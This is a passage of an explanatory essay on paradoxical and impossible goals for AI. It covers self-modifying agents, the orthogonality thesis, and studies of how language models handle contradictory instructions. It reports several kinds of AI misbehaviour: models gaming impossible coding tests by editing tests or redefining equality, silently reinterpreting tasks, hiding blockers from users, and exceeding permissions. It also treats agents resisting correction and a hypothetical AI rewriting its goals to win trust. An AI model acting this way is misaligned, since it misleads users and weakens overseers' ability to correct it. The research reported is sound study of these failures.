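Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved when the argument holds in a formal model. The agent must anticipate how changing itself would affect its later actions, and it must judge the future by its current utility function. They illustrate this with a chess-playing AI that discovers a command for changing its utility function so that everything scores 1. How it responds depends on its design:

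- A "realistic" agent meets both conditions. It sees that its later self would no longer try to win, so it doesn't use the command.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but doesn't take into account how the change would affect its later actions. It is indifferent to the command and may damage itself by accident.
- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. It uses the command, which guarantees it the highest possible score.

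### When there is nothing to protect

Everitt and colleagues' agents add up utility over time, with each step counting for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a realistic agent's current utility function gives the value c to every outcome. Whatever the agent does, and whatever new utility function it installs, the total by its current standard is

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

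For "press and do not press", c is 0, so the total is 0 whether the agent keeps that goal or starts maximising paperclips. If c is ½ and γ is 0.9, the total is 5 either way. In both cases, the agent gains nothing by keeping or changing its goal.

This is consistent with Everitt and colleagues' proof that a realistic agent's later choices will remain optimal by its original utility function. When utility is constant, every choice is optimal, so the theorem allows any change.

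A hedonistic agent has a strong reason to rewrite itself if its goal is impossible. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, it expects a total utility of 0 if it keeps the goal "press and do not press", and 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 if it switches to a utility function that always gives 1.

A realistic agent might still change its goal by chance. If its tie-breaking rule gives it a 1% chance each day of adopting some ordinary goal, the probability that it does so within a year is about 97%. It will usually keep the new goal, because it then has a reason to protect it. Before the change, the agent has no reason to stop engineers from correcting it. That is an advantage over other realistic agents, which Everitt and colleagues expect to resist correction even when their designers have specified the wrong goal.

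Even a small credence that the goal is achievable can remove this advantage. The agent looking for a disproof of modus ponens would expect a later self with a different goal to search less. It would therefore protect its goal and resist correction, even though success is almost certainly impossible.

The theorem assumes that an agent's utility doesn't depend on its changes to itself, so it doesn't cover some self-referential goals, such as "no longer have this goal." This goal is consistent, like a person's wish to stop wanting cigarettes. It gives the agent a reason to rewrite itself, and the agent can achieve the goal by doing so.

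### Reinterpreting or only appearing to

Patrik Lindenfors, an evolutionary biologist, asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that, if it did, maximising paperclips would never have been its real goal. The real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that one".

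The same reply applies to many machines that seem to reinterpret a paradoxical goal. Suppose a robot receives the text "fail at this goal", asks the author what it means, and presses the button because the author wanted it pressed. The robot's final goal was to do what the author meant, and the text was only evidence of that. The robot reinterpreted an instruction but kept its final goal. Loosemore's checking code would have the same effect if its result were always final.

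de Blanc's agent really does reinterpret its goal. Its utility function was about a corridor of four squares, and a separate procedure converted it into one about a corridor of five. The old utility function didn't ask for this conversion. The designer had to supply the procedure, including its standard for what counts as a good match.

If the robot learns that the author was joking about the button, it will change its plans. But de Blanc's agent would ignore new evidence about the author, because its translation depends only on the structure of the two models.

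A robot that tries to do what its goal's author meant can't always avoid the paradox. If the author understood "fail at this goal" and meant exactly that, the robot does what the author meant if and only if it doesn't. It then has to rely on its other goals, such as fulfilling the author's other wishes.

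## Whether such goals refute the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis as follows: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can ..." In other words, he says, more or less any level of intelligence could accompany more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A machine could be extremely good at all three and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

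Read literally, "any final goal" in the orthogonality thesis includes "fail at this goal". If a highly intelligent agent can't hold that goal, or can't act on it, the thesis looks false.

### Why the thesis matters

Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the standard argument that AI threatens human existence to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not control it.
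2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis without "more or less", so a single exception would refute it. But the argument needs only that a superintelligence could have one of the many goals that would lead it to harm people. Tarsney accordingly uses the thesis only to say that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it cares about human welfare or dislikes power. Arbital infers from the thesis that people can build a nice AI, and that if they make a mistake, the AI won't automatically decide to be nice.

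These are claims about what is possible. The word "orthogonal" can also suggest a claim about what is likely, namely that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that the name invites this confusion, since popular answers on a statistics forum explain "orthogonal" as "not correlated". The first claim doesn't establish the second, just as an engineer's ability to build a car that only drives backwards doesn't tell us how many such cars are on the road. Bostrom notes that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build, and Armstrong defends only the claim that such agents can exist.

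Paradoxical goals threaten the claim about possibility. They have little bearing on the other claim, because hardly anyone would give a machine the goal "fail at this goal" on purpose.

### The exceptions that defenders accept

Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false". His examples include an agent that wants to be much less efficient (his preferred term for less intelligent), one that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient, and one that wants to prove the Gödel statement of its own more intelligent self. The first agent could start at any level of intelligence, but it wouldn't stay there for long, and it is hard to see how it would have become intelligent. Bostrom makes a similar concession about a mind that urgently wants to be stupid.

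Whether the desire to be stupid is a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis depends on how long an agent must be able to combine that desire with high intelligence. If a brilliant machine acquires the desire at noon and deletes half its memory at five past, a highly intelligent agent has had the goal for five minutes. It also depends on the exact goal. An agent that wants there to be as little intelligence in the world as possible, including its own, has a reason to stay intelligent until it has reduced intelligence everywhere else.

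Armstrong's restricted orthogonality thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal, with two exceptions. He excludes goals that intrinsically refer to the agent's intelligence and goals that are too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. The thesis still covers logically impossible goals, such as constructing a disproof of modus ponens. It also covers "Fail at this goal", because that goal refers to its own achievement and not to anyone's intelligence.

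In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) take Bostrom's "more or less" as a sign that he was describing what we should typically expect to be possible, not an infallible principle. They count the goal of being stupid as a real exception and refer readers to Häggström's earlier paper for more examples.

Häggström's earlier paper, which raises the problem of self-referential contradictions, also examines the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as survival. He finds that the validity and scope of both this thesis and the orthogonality thesis can be criticized, but that the criticisms are "far from conclusive". They are reasons for caution about predictions based on the theses, and for further work on where the theses apply. In a 2018 blog post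 about the paper, Häggström stresses that the theses are less precise than mathematical theorems and that he doesn't intend to show that they are wrong or useless.

This verdict seems right for the self-referential cases. A single exception would refute a claim about every goal, but a claim about "more or less any" goal can still hold if the exceptions are few and we can say what is wrong with them. The thesis would be harder to defend if we had to keep adding exceptions that we couldn't explain.

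### Rewards that nobody can pay

Armstrong's arguments support the orthogonality thesis better for some impossible goals than for others. He first argues that any measurable goal can be turned into a reward signal that the agent receives only when it achieves the goal. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, would then maximise that signal.

The correct reward signal for "press and do not press" is always zero. AIXI can run with this signal, though every action will have equal value. The goal "fail at this goal" has no correct signal, because the agent should receive the reward exactly when it doesn't receive it. An engineer could build a device that checks once a second and gives a reward if it gave none the second before. But this device would reward the agent for a different goal, one that refers to an earlier result instead of its own. Armstrong's argument therefore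 covers the contradictory goal but not the liar-like one.

Armstrong also lists what someone would have to believe to deny the thesis for a goal G, including that a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve G. He finds this belief extraordinary, and it is when the goal is to make paperclips. But no society could make a number both even and odd, however motivated it was. The belief is true for impossible goals, so having to hold it gives us no reason to accept the thesis for them.

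Arbital's version of the thesis handles such goals better because it doesn't claim that an agent will be good at achieving whatever it wants. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form is that building such an agent also adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Arbital tests this with a thought experiment in which aliens offer people a fortune for achieving a goal. If people could work out how to earn the money, an agent that wanted the same result for its own sake could do at least as well.

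One of Arbital's examples is the goal of making a digital fingerprint of the quantum state of the universe equal zero as often as possible. Nobody would know how to do this for any sum of money, so we shouldn't expect an agent with this goal to do any better. Nobody would know how to achieve the contradictory goal about the apples either, so an agent's failure at it isn't evidence that the agent lacks intelligence.

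The test also gives a clear answer for "press or fail at this goal", since a paid human would press the button and collect the money. It doesn't work for "fail at this goal", because if the aliens promise to pay exactly when that goal is achieved, they can't consistently decide whether they owe anything. The agent is no worse off than the human here, but "doing as well as the human" no longer has a clear meaning.

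Arbital separately limits the thesis to goals that specify results, which excludes goals that require a particular way of thinking, such as making paperclips "for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips". This doesn't clearly exclude "fail at this goal", which doesn't specify how the agent should think but doesn't describe an ordinary result either. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) applies the thesis more broadly, to agents that pursue "any world state, possible or not". This includes "press and do not press", which describes an impossible state. It is less clear that "fail at this goal" describes a state at all.

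### Does a goal have to be able to guide action?

Someone might object that these aren't real goals, because a goal must be able to guide what an agent does. In the same paper that discusses Müller and Cannon, Häggström takes an AI's goal to be whatever it acts towards achieving. By that standard, an agent looking for a disproof of modus ponens has a goal, even though it will never find one, but an agent that wants to both press and not press, and is certain that every action will fail, has no goal because it doesn't act towards anything.

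Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a related problem for arguments that agents will seek resources. Even if a goal can be about anything, these arguments require an account of what "promoting" a goal means. On a simple probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. On this account, nothing promotes a goal whose chance of success is fixed at zero, so an agent could have such a goal without having any reason to gather resources for it.

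A looser standard for having a goal is based on how the goal is connected to the rest of the agent. Bostrom suggests that motivations may have to be integrated with an agent's decision processes, but this doesn't obviously require them to favour one action over another. For example, a program might read its goal from a file and calculate the expected utility of each action. It presses if the file contains "press", but if the file contains "press and do not press", the actions tie. The program uses the file in both cases, so it seems natural to say that it has the second goal too.

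Neither standard makes "fail at this goal" a clear counterexample to the thesis. If it isn't a final goal, it can't be a counterexample, because the thesis is only about final goals. If it is a final goal because a program reads it from a file, a very intelligent program could read it too. The designer would have to keep the paradox from spreading through the program's beliefs, but the thesis requires only that some design works.

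To show that goals depend on intelligence, we need a goal that a less intelligent agent can hold and a more intelligent one can't. Some impossible goals may be like this. Suppose a simple agent wants to find the largest prime number and doesn't know that there isn't one. It will keep testing larger numbers. A more intelligent agent knows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent drops a goal once it believes the goal is impossible, so only the simple agent can keep this one, though both can under the looser standard.

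| Goal | Could a less intelligent agent hold it? | Could a highly intelligent agent hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | Yes | Yes |
| Become much less intelligent | Yes | Perhaps only briefly |
| Find the largest prime | Yes | Only if an agent can hold a goal it knows to be impossible |
| Fail at this goal | Only if anyone can hold a paradoxical goal | Only if anyone can hold a paradoxical goal |

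So the prime-number goal is a better counterexample than the liar-like goal, although it doesn't refer to itself. But it is a counterexample only on a demanding view of what it takes to have a goal.

Whether such goals refute the thesis also depends on how intelligence is defined. If we measured intelligence by how often an agent achieves its own goal, every agent with an impossible goal would score zero, and the thesis would be false by definition. That would be an odd measure, because changing a machine's goal from "find the largest prime" to "find a large prime" would raise its score even though the machine was otherwise the same. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem, since an agent can be excellent at prediction and planning even if its goal is impossible.

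### Agents that are part of the world

A much broader objection uses Armstrong's exclusion against him. Its argument can be set out in five steps:

1. An AI that acts on the physical world needs an accurate model of that world.
2. A powerful AI is an important part of the world, so its model has to include the AI itself.
3. The AI's goal is about the world, so it refers to the AI's own machinery as well.
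4. The thesis doesn't apply to goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or to any part of the machinery behind it.
5. So the thesis fully applies to an AI that only plays chess, but not to a powerful AI that acts on the real world.

Supporters of this argument can also point to a practical problem. An AI might have one component that keeps its model accurate and another that searches for actions that score well according to the model. The search might find that the easiest way to raise the score is to corrupt the model. To prevent this, the argument goes, the designer has to add "don't break the model" to the AI's goal. Every workable goal would then have to include this protection, so the AI couldn't have just any goal.

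An agent can value an accurate model as a means to its final goal. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to learn about steel, factories and its own arms, because these affect how many paperclips it can make. It needs some model before it can work out that a better one would be useful, but the designer can supply that first model without making accuracy a final goal, much as a programmer supplies a chess program with the rules.

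An agent can also protect its model as a means to its goal, without a separate rule telling it to. Suppose a robot can either run its machine, which would make 500 paperclips, or tamper with its counter so that it reads a million. If its goal is a high reading, tampering achieves that goal, even if the designer wanted something else. If its goal is real paperclips, it evaluates both plans with its present, undamaged model, which predicts 500 paperclips from the first plan and none from the second, so it leaves the counter alone.

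An agent about to be destroyed may have no further use for an accurate model, and supporters of the objection accept this as an exception to their rule. We would expect this exception if accuracy is valuable only as a means.

Step 3 of the argument is mistaken, because a robot's model can include the robot without its goal being about the robot. The condition for satisfying the goal "make a thousand paperclips" refers only to paperclips, even if the robot melts down its own arm for steel. Armstrong excludes only goals that refer to the agent's intelligence *intrinsically*, and this goal doesn't.

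Löb's theorem makes it difficult for an agent to reason about its later self, as an agent in the real world has to do. One could also object to the thesis on these grounds, but this Löbian obstacle doesn't depend on what the agent wants. A proof-based agent would have the same trouble approving its successor whether both cared about human welfare or paperclips. Arbital says that special difficulties would count against the thesis if they affected every goal except being nice. It adds that, in formal models of self-modifying agents up to early 2017, designers could still choose any utility function.

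### Do the exceptions reach paperclips?

Müller and Cannon have a different reason for doubting that a superintelligence would turn the world into paperclips. They argue that the first premise of the risk argument is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to reason about ethics, while the second is about the narrower skill of achieving given goals. An AI with general intelligence could reflect on its goal and see that it is bad.

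Häggström replies that intelligence involves rejecting false claims as well as discovering true ones. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. To an AI that cares only about winning games of Go, "killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal" means that killing everyone would lead to fewer wins. That is false when the number of wins is held equal, so greater intelligence won't lead the AI to accept it. Häggström leaves open whether objective moral facts, if there are any, could change the AI's mind.

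This defence doesn't work for contradictory goals. No action can achieve the goal "press and do not press", whatever the agent cares about, and a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice this. But the exception doesn't extend to paperclips, because wanting more of them involves no contradiction for an agent to discover by thinking harder.

Other exceptions do apply to the goal of making paperclips. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a paperclip-making AI learns that its programmers may switch it off. It rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, because it expects to make more paperclips if they trust it. Miller and colleagues conclude that an AI's goals can depend on its intelligence when it has to deal with other powerful agents. They distinguish a strong thesis, that nearly every combination of goal and intelligence is possible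 in any environment, from a weak one, that each is possible in some environment. (Arbital's distinction instead concerns the difficulty of building the agent.) They reject only the strong thesis, and say their analysis doesn't weaken the case for taking AI risk seriously. At the end of their story, the AI gives paperclips only a small share of its attention, but still uses resources on them that could have supported trillions of people.

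Paul Christiano's doubts also concern ordinary goals. According to Arbital, he gives significant probability to the idea that powerful AI systems could stably keep only some tractable goals. For example, perhaps the only goals designers can reliably train into an AI concern its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. This would rule out paperclips as a final goal, but it might also rule out human welfare. In the article's comments, he notes that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news.

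Recent critics question whether intelligence and values are separable. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume the two are completely separate. In living things, it argues, perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* agrees that beliefs and values can't be cleanly separated, and adds that they change in a particular direction. On this view, drives such as self-preservation are more than tools for whatever final goal an agent has.

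These arguments may well show which goals to expect from agents that evolve or compete, but not that an agent with a different goal is impossible to build. Even evolution has allowed much variety. Armstrong's examples from our own species include saints, serial killers, instinctive accountants and conceptual artists.

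## How language models respond to impossible and paradoxical instructions

In experiments on language models, the impossible demand is an instruction in the prompt rather than a final goal, so any aims the model acquired in training affect how it responds. Most of the demands are contradictions that do not refer to themselves. We can sort the responses to these demands into partial compliance, refusal, cheating, reinterpretation, endless reasoning and arbitrary output.

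### Keeping one requirement and dropping another

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, short writing tasks with up to twelve requirements each. Proofs show that no text can meet all the requirements in 444 of the prompts, which fall into 19 types. One type requires a text that avoids a certain letter but includes words containing it. Simple programs checked each requirement, and no model passed every check on any of these 444 prompts.

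When two requirements directly contradicted each other, the models tended to meet the same one. The third column below shows how often they met each requirement in the conflict, and the last column shows how often they met it when it was the only requirement.

| Kept more often | Dropped more often | Met in the conflict | Met on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include certain words | Avoid a letter in those words | 73–100% and 0–7% | 98% and 47% |
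| Use no digits | Include numbers with a given sum | 84–91% and 0% | 99% and 49% |
| Alternate long and short sentences | Change sentence length in one direction only | 56% and 7% | 87% and 52% |
| Put animals in order, all with an "r" in their names | Avoid the letter "r" | 33% and 7% | 65% and 47% |
| Begin each sentence with the last word of the one before | Never repeat a word | 62% and 2% | 86% and 47% |

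Vasileva describes the first three rows with three rules: models prefer including something concrete to avoiding something abstract, prohibitions to demands, and natural patterns to artificial ones. For the last two rows, which rest on only three prompts each, Vasileva suggests that models keep the requirement they have already done more planning for. A simpler explanation may be that the models fail at the harder requirement. In every row, they kept the one they meet more often on its own, as the last column shows.

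A text can always meet one of the two requirements, but many responses met neither. For the animals, the success rates for the two requirements add up to only 40%, so at least 60% of responses failed both. A planner that relaxed as few requirements as possible would never fail both.

Hiding the contradiction in a longer list made little difference. With two to six other requirements in the prompt, models still included the required words 82–89% of the time and avoided the forbidden letter at most 4% of the time. In most of the impossible prompts, however, many requirements competed at once, and models mainly failed at the ones that need careful counting. We can't tell whether they gave those up to meet the others, because even with eight compatible requirements, models met all eight only 5.7% of the time.

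### Whether models mention the conflict

Vasileva's programs check only the requirements, so the results don't show whether the models noticed a contradiction or told the user about it. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines both questions with slightly older models by adding conflicting requirements to everyday tasks. For example, one email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

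When the researchers asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, most of the leading models did well. On a scale that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. But when the researchers just gave the models the task, GPT-4o answered without mentioning the conflict in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of the six models in this part of the study, mentioned it in 45% of cases, asking the user what to do in 36% and resolving the conflict itself in 9%.

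The silence is therefore not just a lack of ability, although a direct question also tells the model what to look for. When He and colleagues added an instruction to check for conflicts and ask about them, the share of conflicts that GPT-4o failed to mention fell from 97% to 4%, but it also asked for clarification on 40% of the instructions without conflicts.

The models were also more likely to follow whichever of two conflicting requirements came later in the prompt. If a user asked for both "press" and "do not press", the order might therefore determine which one the model followed. Vasileva found that position had almost no effect across longer lists, so the effect may be limited to direct conflicts.

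Newer models can also fail to report what blocked their work. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that in two tests these models failed to mention such obstacles, for example a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

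A missing file involves no contradiction, but the user's position is similar. In both cases, they receive work that looks finished and have no reason to suspect that part of the task was never done.

### Cheating

Programmers check code with tests, short programs that run it and compare the results with the expected ones. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) edited such tests to contradict the written description of the task. In some tasks they changed one expected result, so that a test might require a program to classify 7 as not prime. In others they kept the original test and added a conflicting one, so that a function had to return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

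The models had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any model that passed had cheated. When repairing large programs, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On short programming puzzles with one altered result, it passed only 2.9%.

Some models edited the tests. Others redefined "equal" so that a single result counted as equal to both 4 and 5, or counted the tests' calls to the function and returned 4 the first time and 5 the second. Even when a demand is contradictory as intended, it may be possible to satisfy the program that checks it. Vasileva's models had no access to the programs that checked their answers, which may be one reason none of them passed.

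Telling a model to stop also made less difference than it might seem, because in the main experiment the software kept reporting failed tests and letting the model try again, up to ten attempts. When Zhong and colleagues gave the models a phrase that would end the task and call for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

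The wording of the instructions mattered even more on the short puzzles with conflicting tests. GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of them with looser instructions and 1% with the strictest ones. The loosest version told the model to follow the description, pass every test and not modify the tests, which no honest program could do. The strictest version allowed the model to obey by stopping. So part of the cheating under the loosest version occurred because the model had no honest way to comply. That can't explain all of the cheating, since o3 still cheated on 33% of the puzzles under the strictest version.

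Results for newer models are better but uneven. *Reward Hacking* summarises Anthropic's 2026 system card, a report on safety tests, for Claude Mythos Preview. It gives these cheating rates on impossible tasks:

| Task | Model | No instruction against cheating | Instruction against cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
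| Using a computer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The instruction reduced cheating in three of the four cases, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with it when using a computer.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a test of whether models go beyond their permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, the unmentioned obstacles in the next version show that a model can stay within its permissions and still mislead the user about what it has done.

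### Silent reinterpretation

Reinterpretation is harder to count than cheating, because researchers have to know what the author of the task meant. *Reward Hacking* lists "silently reinterpreting problems" among Mythos Preview's unwanted behaviors, along with inventing input data and getting around explicit rules by reading them too narrowly. For example, a model might replace an unsolvable problem with an easier one and present the result as an answer to the original.

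*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) includes a transcript in which researchers told gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, to focus on its own focus and to "continuously feed output back into input". Taken literally, the second instruction never ends. In its reasoning, the model decided that "we can just output the same text", and it repeated the opening sentence of the prompt. This response fits the wording of the instruction but is probably not what the researchers intended.

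### Why a paradox does not crash the machine

In "I, Mudd", a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, the crew tell an android that a man called Harry always lies. Harry then tells it "I am lying", and the android breaks down. The video game *Portal 2* (2011) parodies this idea. One computer tries to destroy another with the sentence "This sentence is false", but the second answers "true" and carries on.

A language model does not have to resolve a paradox before responding to it. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the amount of calculation for each token does not depend on whether the question has a consistent answer.

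A model can reason until it reaches its output limit. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026), which tested models on statements that refer to one another, set this limit at 4,096 tokens. About 4% of responses reached it, most of them from one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. That figure covers the whole study, which included ordinary logic problems, so we can't attribute it to paradox. A proper test would compare how long a model reasons about an impossible question and about a possible one of similar length and difficulty.

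*The Mirror Loop* (2025) examined models that repeatedly evaluate their own output. The models kept producing text, but it eventually changed little, and they stopped when told to. Agents that act on a computer come closer to an endless loop because other software keeps giving them another turn. The list in *Reward Hacking* includes retrying failed actions hundreds of times. These retries waste time and money, but a limit on the number of turns would end them.

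### Recognising a paradox

A model that could reliably recognise paradoxes could at least warn the user. Bae tested whether four open models can tell a real paradox from a set of statements that only looks like one. Here is an example of the second kind:

- A says that B is true.
- B says that C is false.
- C says that A is false and B is true.

The only assignment that works makes A and B true and C false. We can find it by trying all eight combinations, just as the counting test for goals tries each value of S. Kripke's method assigns no truth values here, because each statement can receive one only after another of the statements does.

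The models could answer that a given statement was true, false or undetermined, or that the whole set was inconsistent. They called 64% of the inconsistent sets inconsistent, but also 43% of the circular sets that had at least one solution. Bae then took the circular sets with exactly one solution and removed the circles by replacing some of the references with the correct values. The solutions stayed the same, but the models' accuracy rose from 32% to 72%, and they answered "inconsistent" 31 percentage points less often.

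These models tend to treat a set as contradictory when Kripke's step-by-step method gets stuck, whether or not the set has a solution. A designer who used them to screen goals would reject many usable goals and accept about a third of the paradoxical ones. The models are small or medium-sized by current standards, and stronger ones might do better.

Bae's study also contains the clearest evidence of arbitrary output. The models used no random sampling, so the same prompt should have given the same answer each time. Bae reran 256 of the prompts one at a time instead of in batches, which changes only tiny rounding errors in the calculations. The final answer changed for 81 of the prompts, almost a third. These prompts included sets with and without circles, so the instability isn't specific to circular ones. The average difference between the two kinds was about the same in both runs, although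 many individual verdicts depended on rounding errors.

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) looked for signs of contradiction and paradox inside Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Lee started with 17 cases, such as a square circle, the liar sentence and a barber who shaves exactly those who don't shave themselves. Rewordings and a coherent variant of each case brought the total to 85 statements. The model had to label each one as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and it chose the expected label 55.3% of the time.

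It recognised 31 of the 32 paradoxes, but only because it used the label "paradox" so freely. It also called 12 of the 24 contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements paradoxes. It was 82.4% accurate at separating coherent statements from the rest, compared with 80% for a program that called every statement incoherent.

The model's internal activations contained more information about whether a statement was coherent than its answers did. Lee trained a simple classifier on these activations, recorded just before the model began to answer. On unseen cases, the classifier distinguished coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only text length reached 54%.

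This suggests that the model's internal state carries some information about whether a statement makes sense. It doesn't show that the model represents contradiction and paradox separately, since the four kinds of statement did not form four clusters, and one of the most promising signals for paradox appeared in only 9% of the paradoxes. The study also has no category for ordinary falsehoods, so it doesn't show how the model represents them. Lee adds that every coherent statement was a specially written variant, so the classifier may have learned to recognise those variants. Even if the model has information about whether a statement makes sense, it might not use it when it answers.

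Bae also tried to build a detector that uses the models' internal states to identify circular statements. It worked almost perfectly when trained and tested on the same model. But when Bae tested it on each model after training it on the other three, it worked well on two models, poorly on one, and got nearly every comparison backwards on Gemma 2 9B. An engineer would therefore have to check such a detector on each new model.

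### The missing test

No one seems to have published an experiment on how language models respond to orders such as "do not follow this instruction." Bae and Lee asked models to judge statements, and a model might correctly call the liar sentence paradoxical but have no good way to respond to the order "Disobey!"

The closest experiment is in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), which gave models 50 paradoxical tasks. One was to prove that 1 + 1 = 3 while confirming that this is false, and another was to present a statement that states both that it is consistent and that it contradicts itself. But each prompt ended by asking the model to reflect on any sense of inner conflict, and the researchers measured how much the model talked about its own experience, not how it handled the task.

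A direct test of how models respond to impossible instructions would need controls, because models also fail to follow unusual instructions that are possible. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told models from the Qwen3.5 family to choose a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On one set of reading questions, the smallest model still chose the right answer for 96% of the questions it could answer correctly under normal instructions, compared with 4% for the largest model. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) found similar differences between larger models. On English tasks that asked for deliberately wrong answers, o3-mini scored 94% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0%.

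Suppose a small model receives a question followed by "do not follow this instruction" and answers the question as usual. It may have ignored the instruction by default, as it would have ignored an instruction to answer wrongly.

Models also make mistakes with self-reference that isn't paradoxical. *I am a Strange Dataset* (2024) showed GPT-4 a sentence stating that every word in it appears twice in a row. GPT-4 agreed, although this is true of all but the last two words, which appear only once. When Vasileva asked newer models only to write a sentence that correctly states its own word count, they succeeded 22% of the time.

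Researchers could compare "do not follow this instruction" with similar but non-paradoxical orders, such as "do not follow the next instruction", and with a plain contradiction. They could ask the model to press a button or leave it alone, and record what it does as well as what it says. By repeating each prompt many times and varying the order of the options, they could tell a stable way of handling the paradox from an arbitrary choice.
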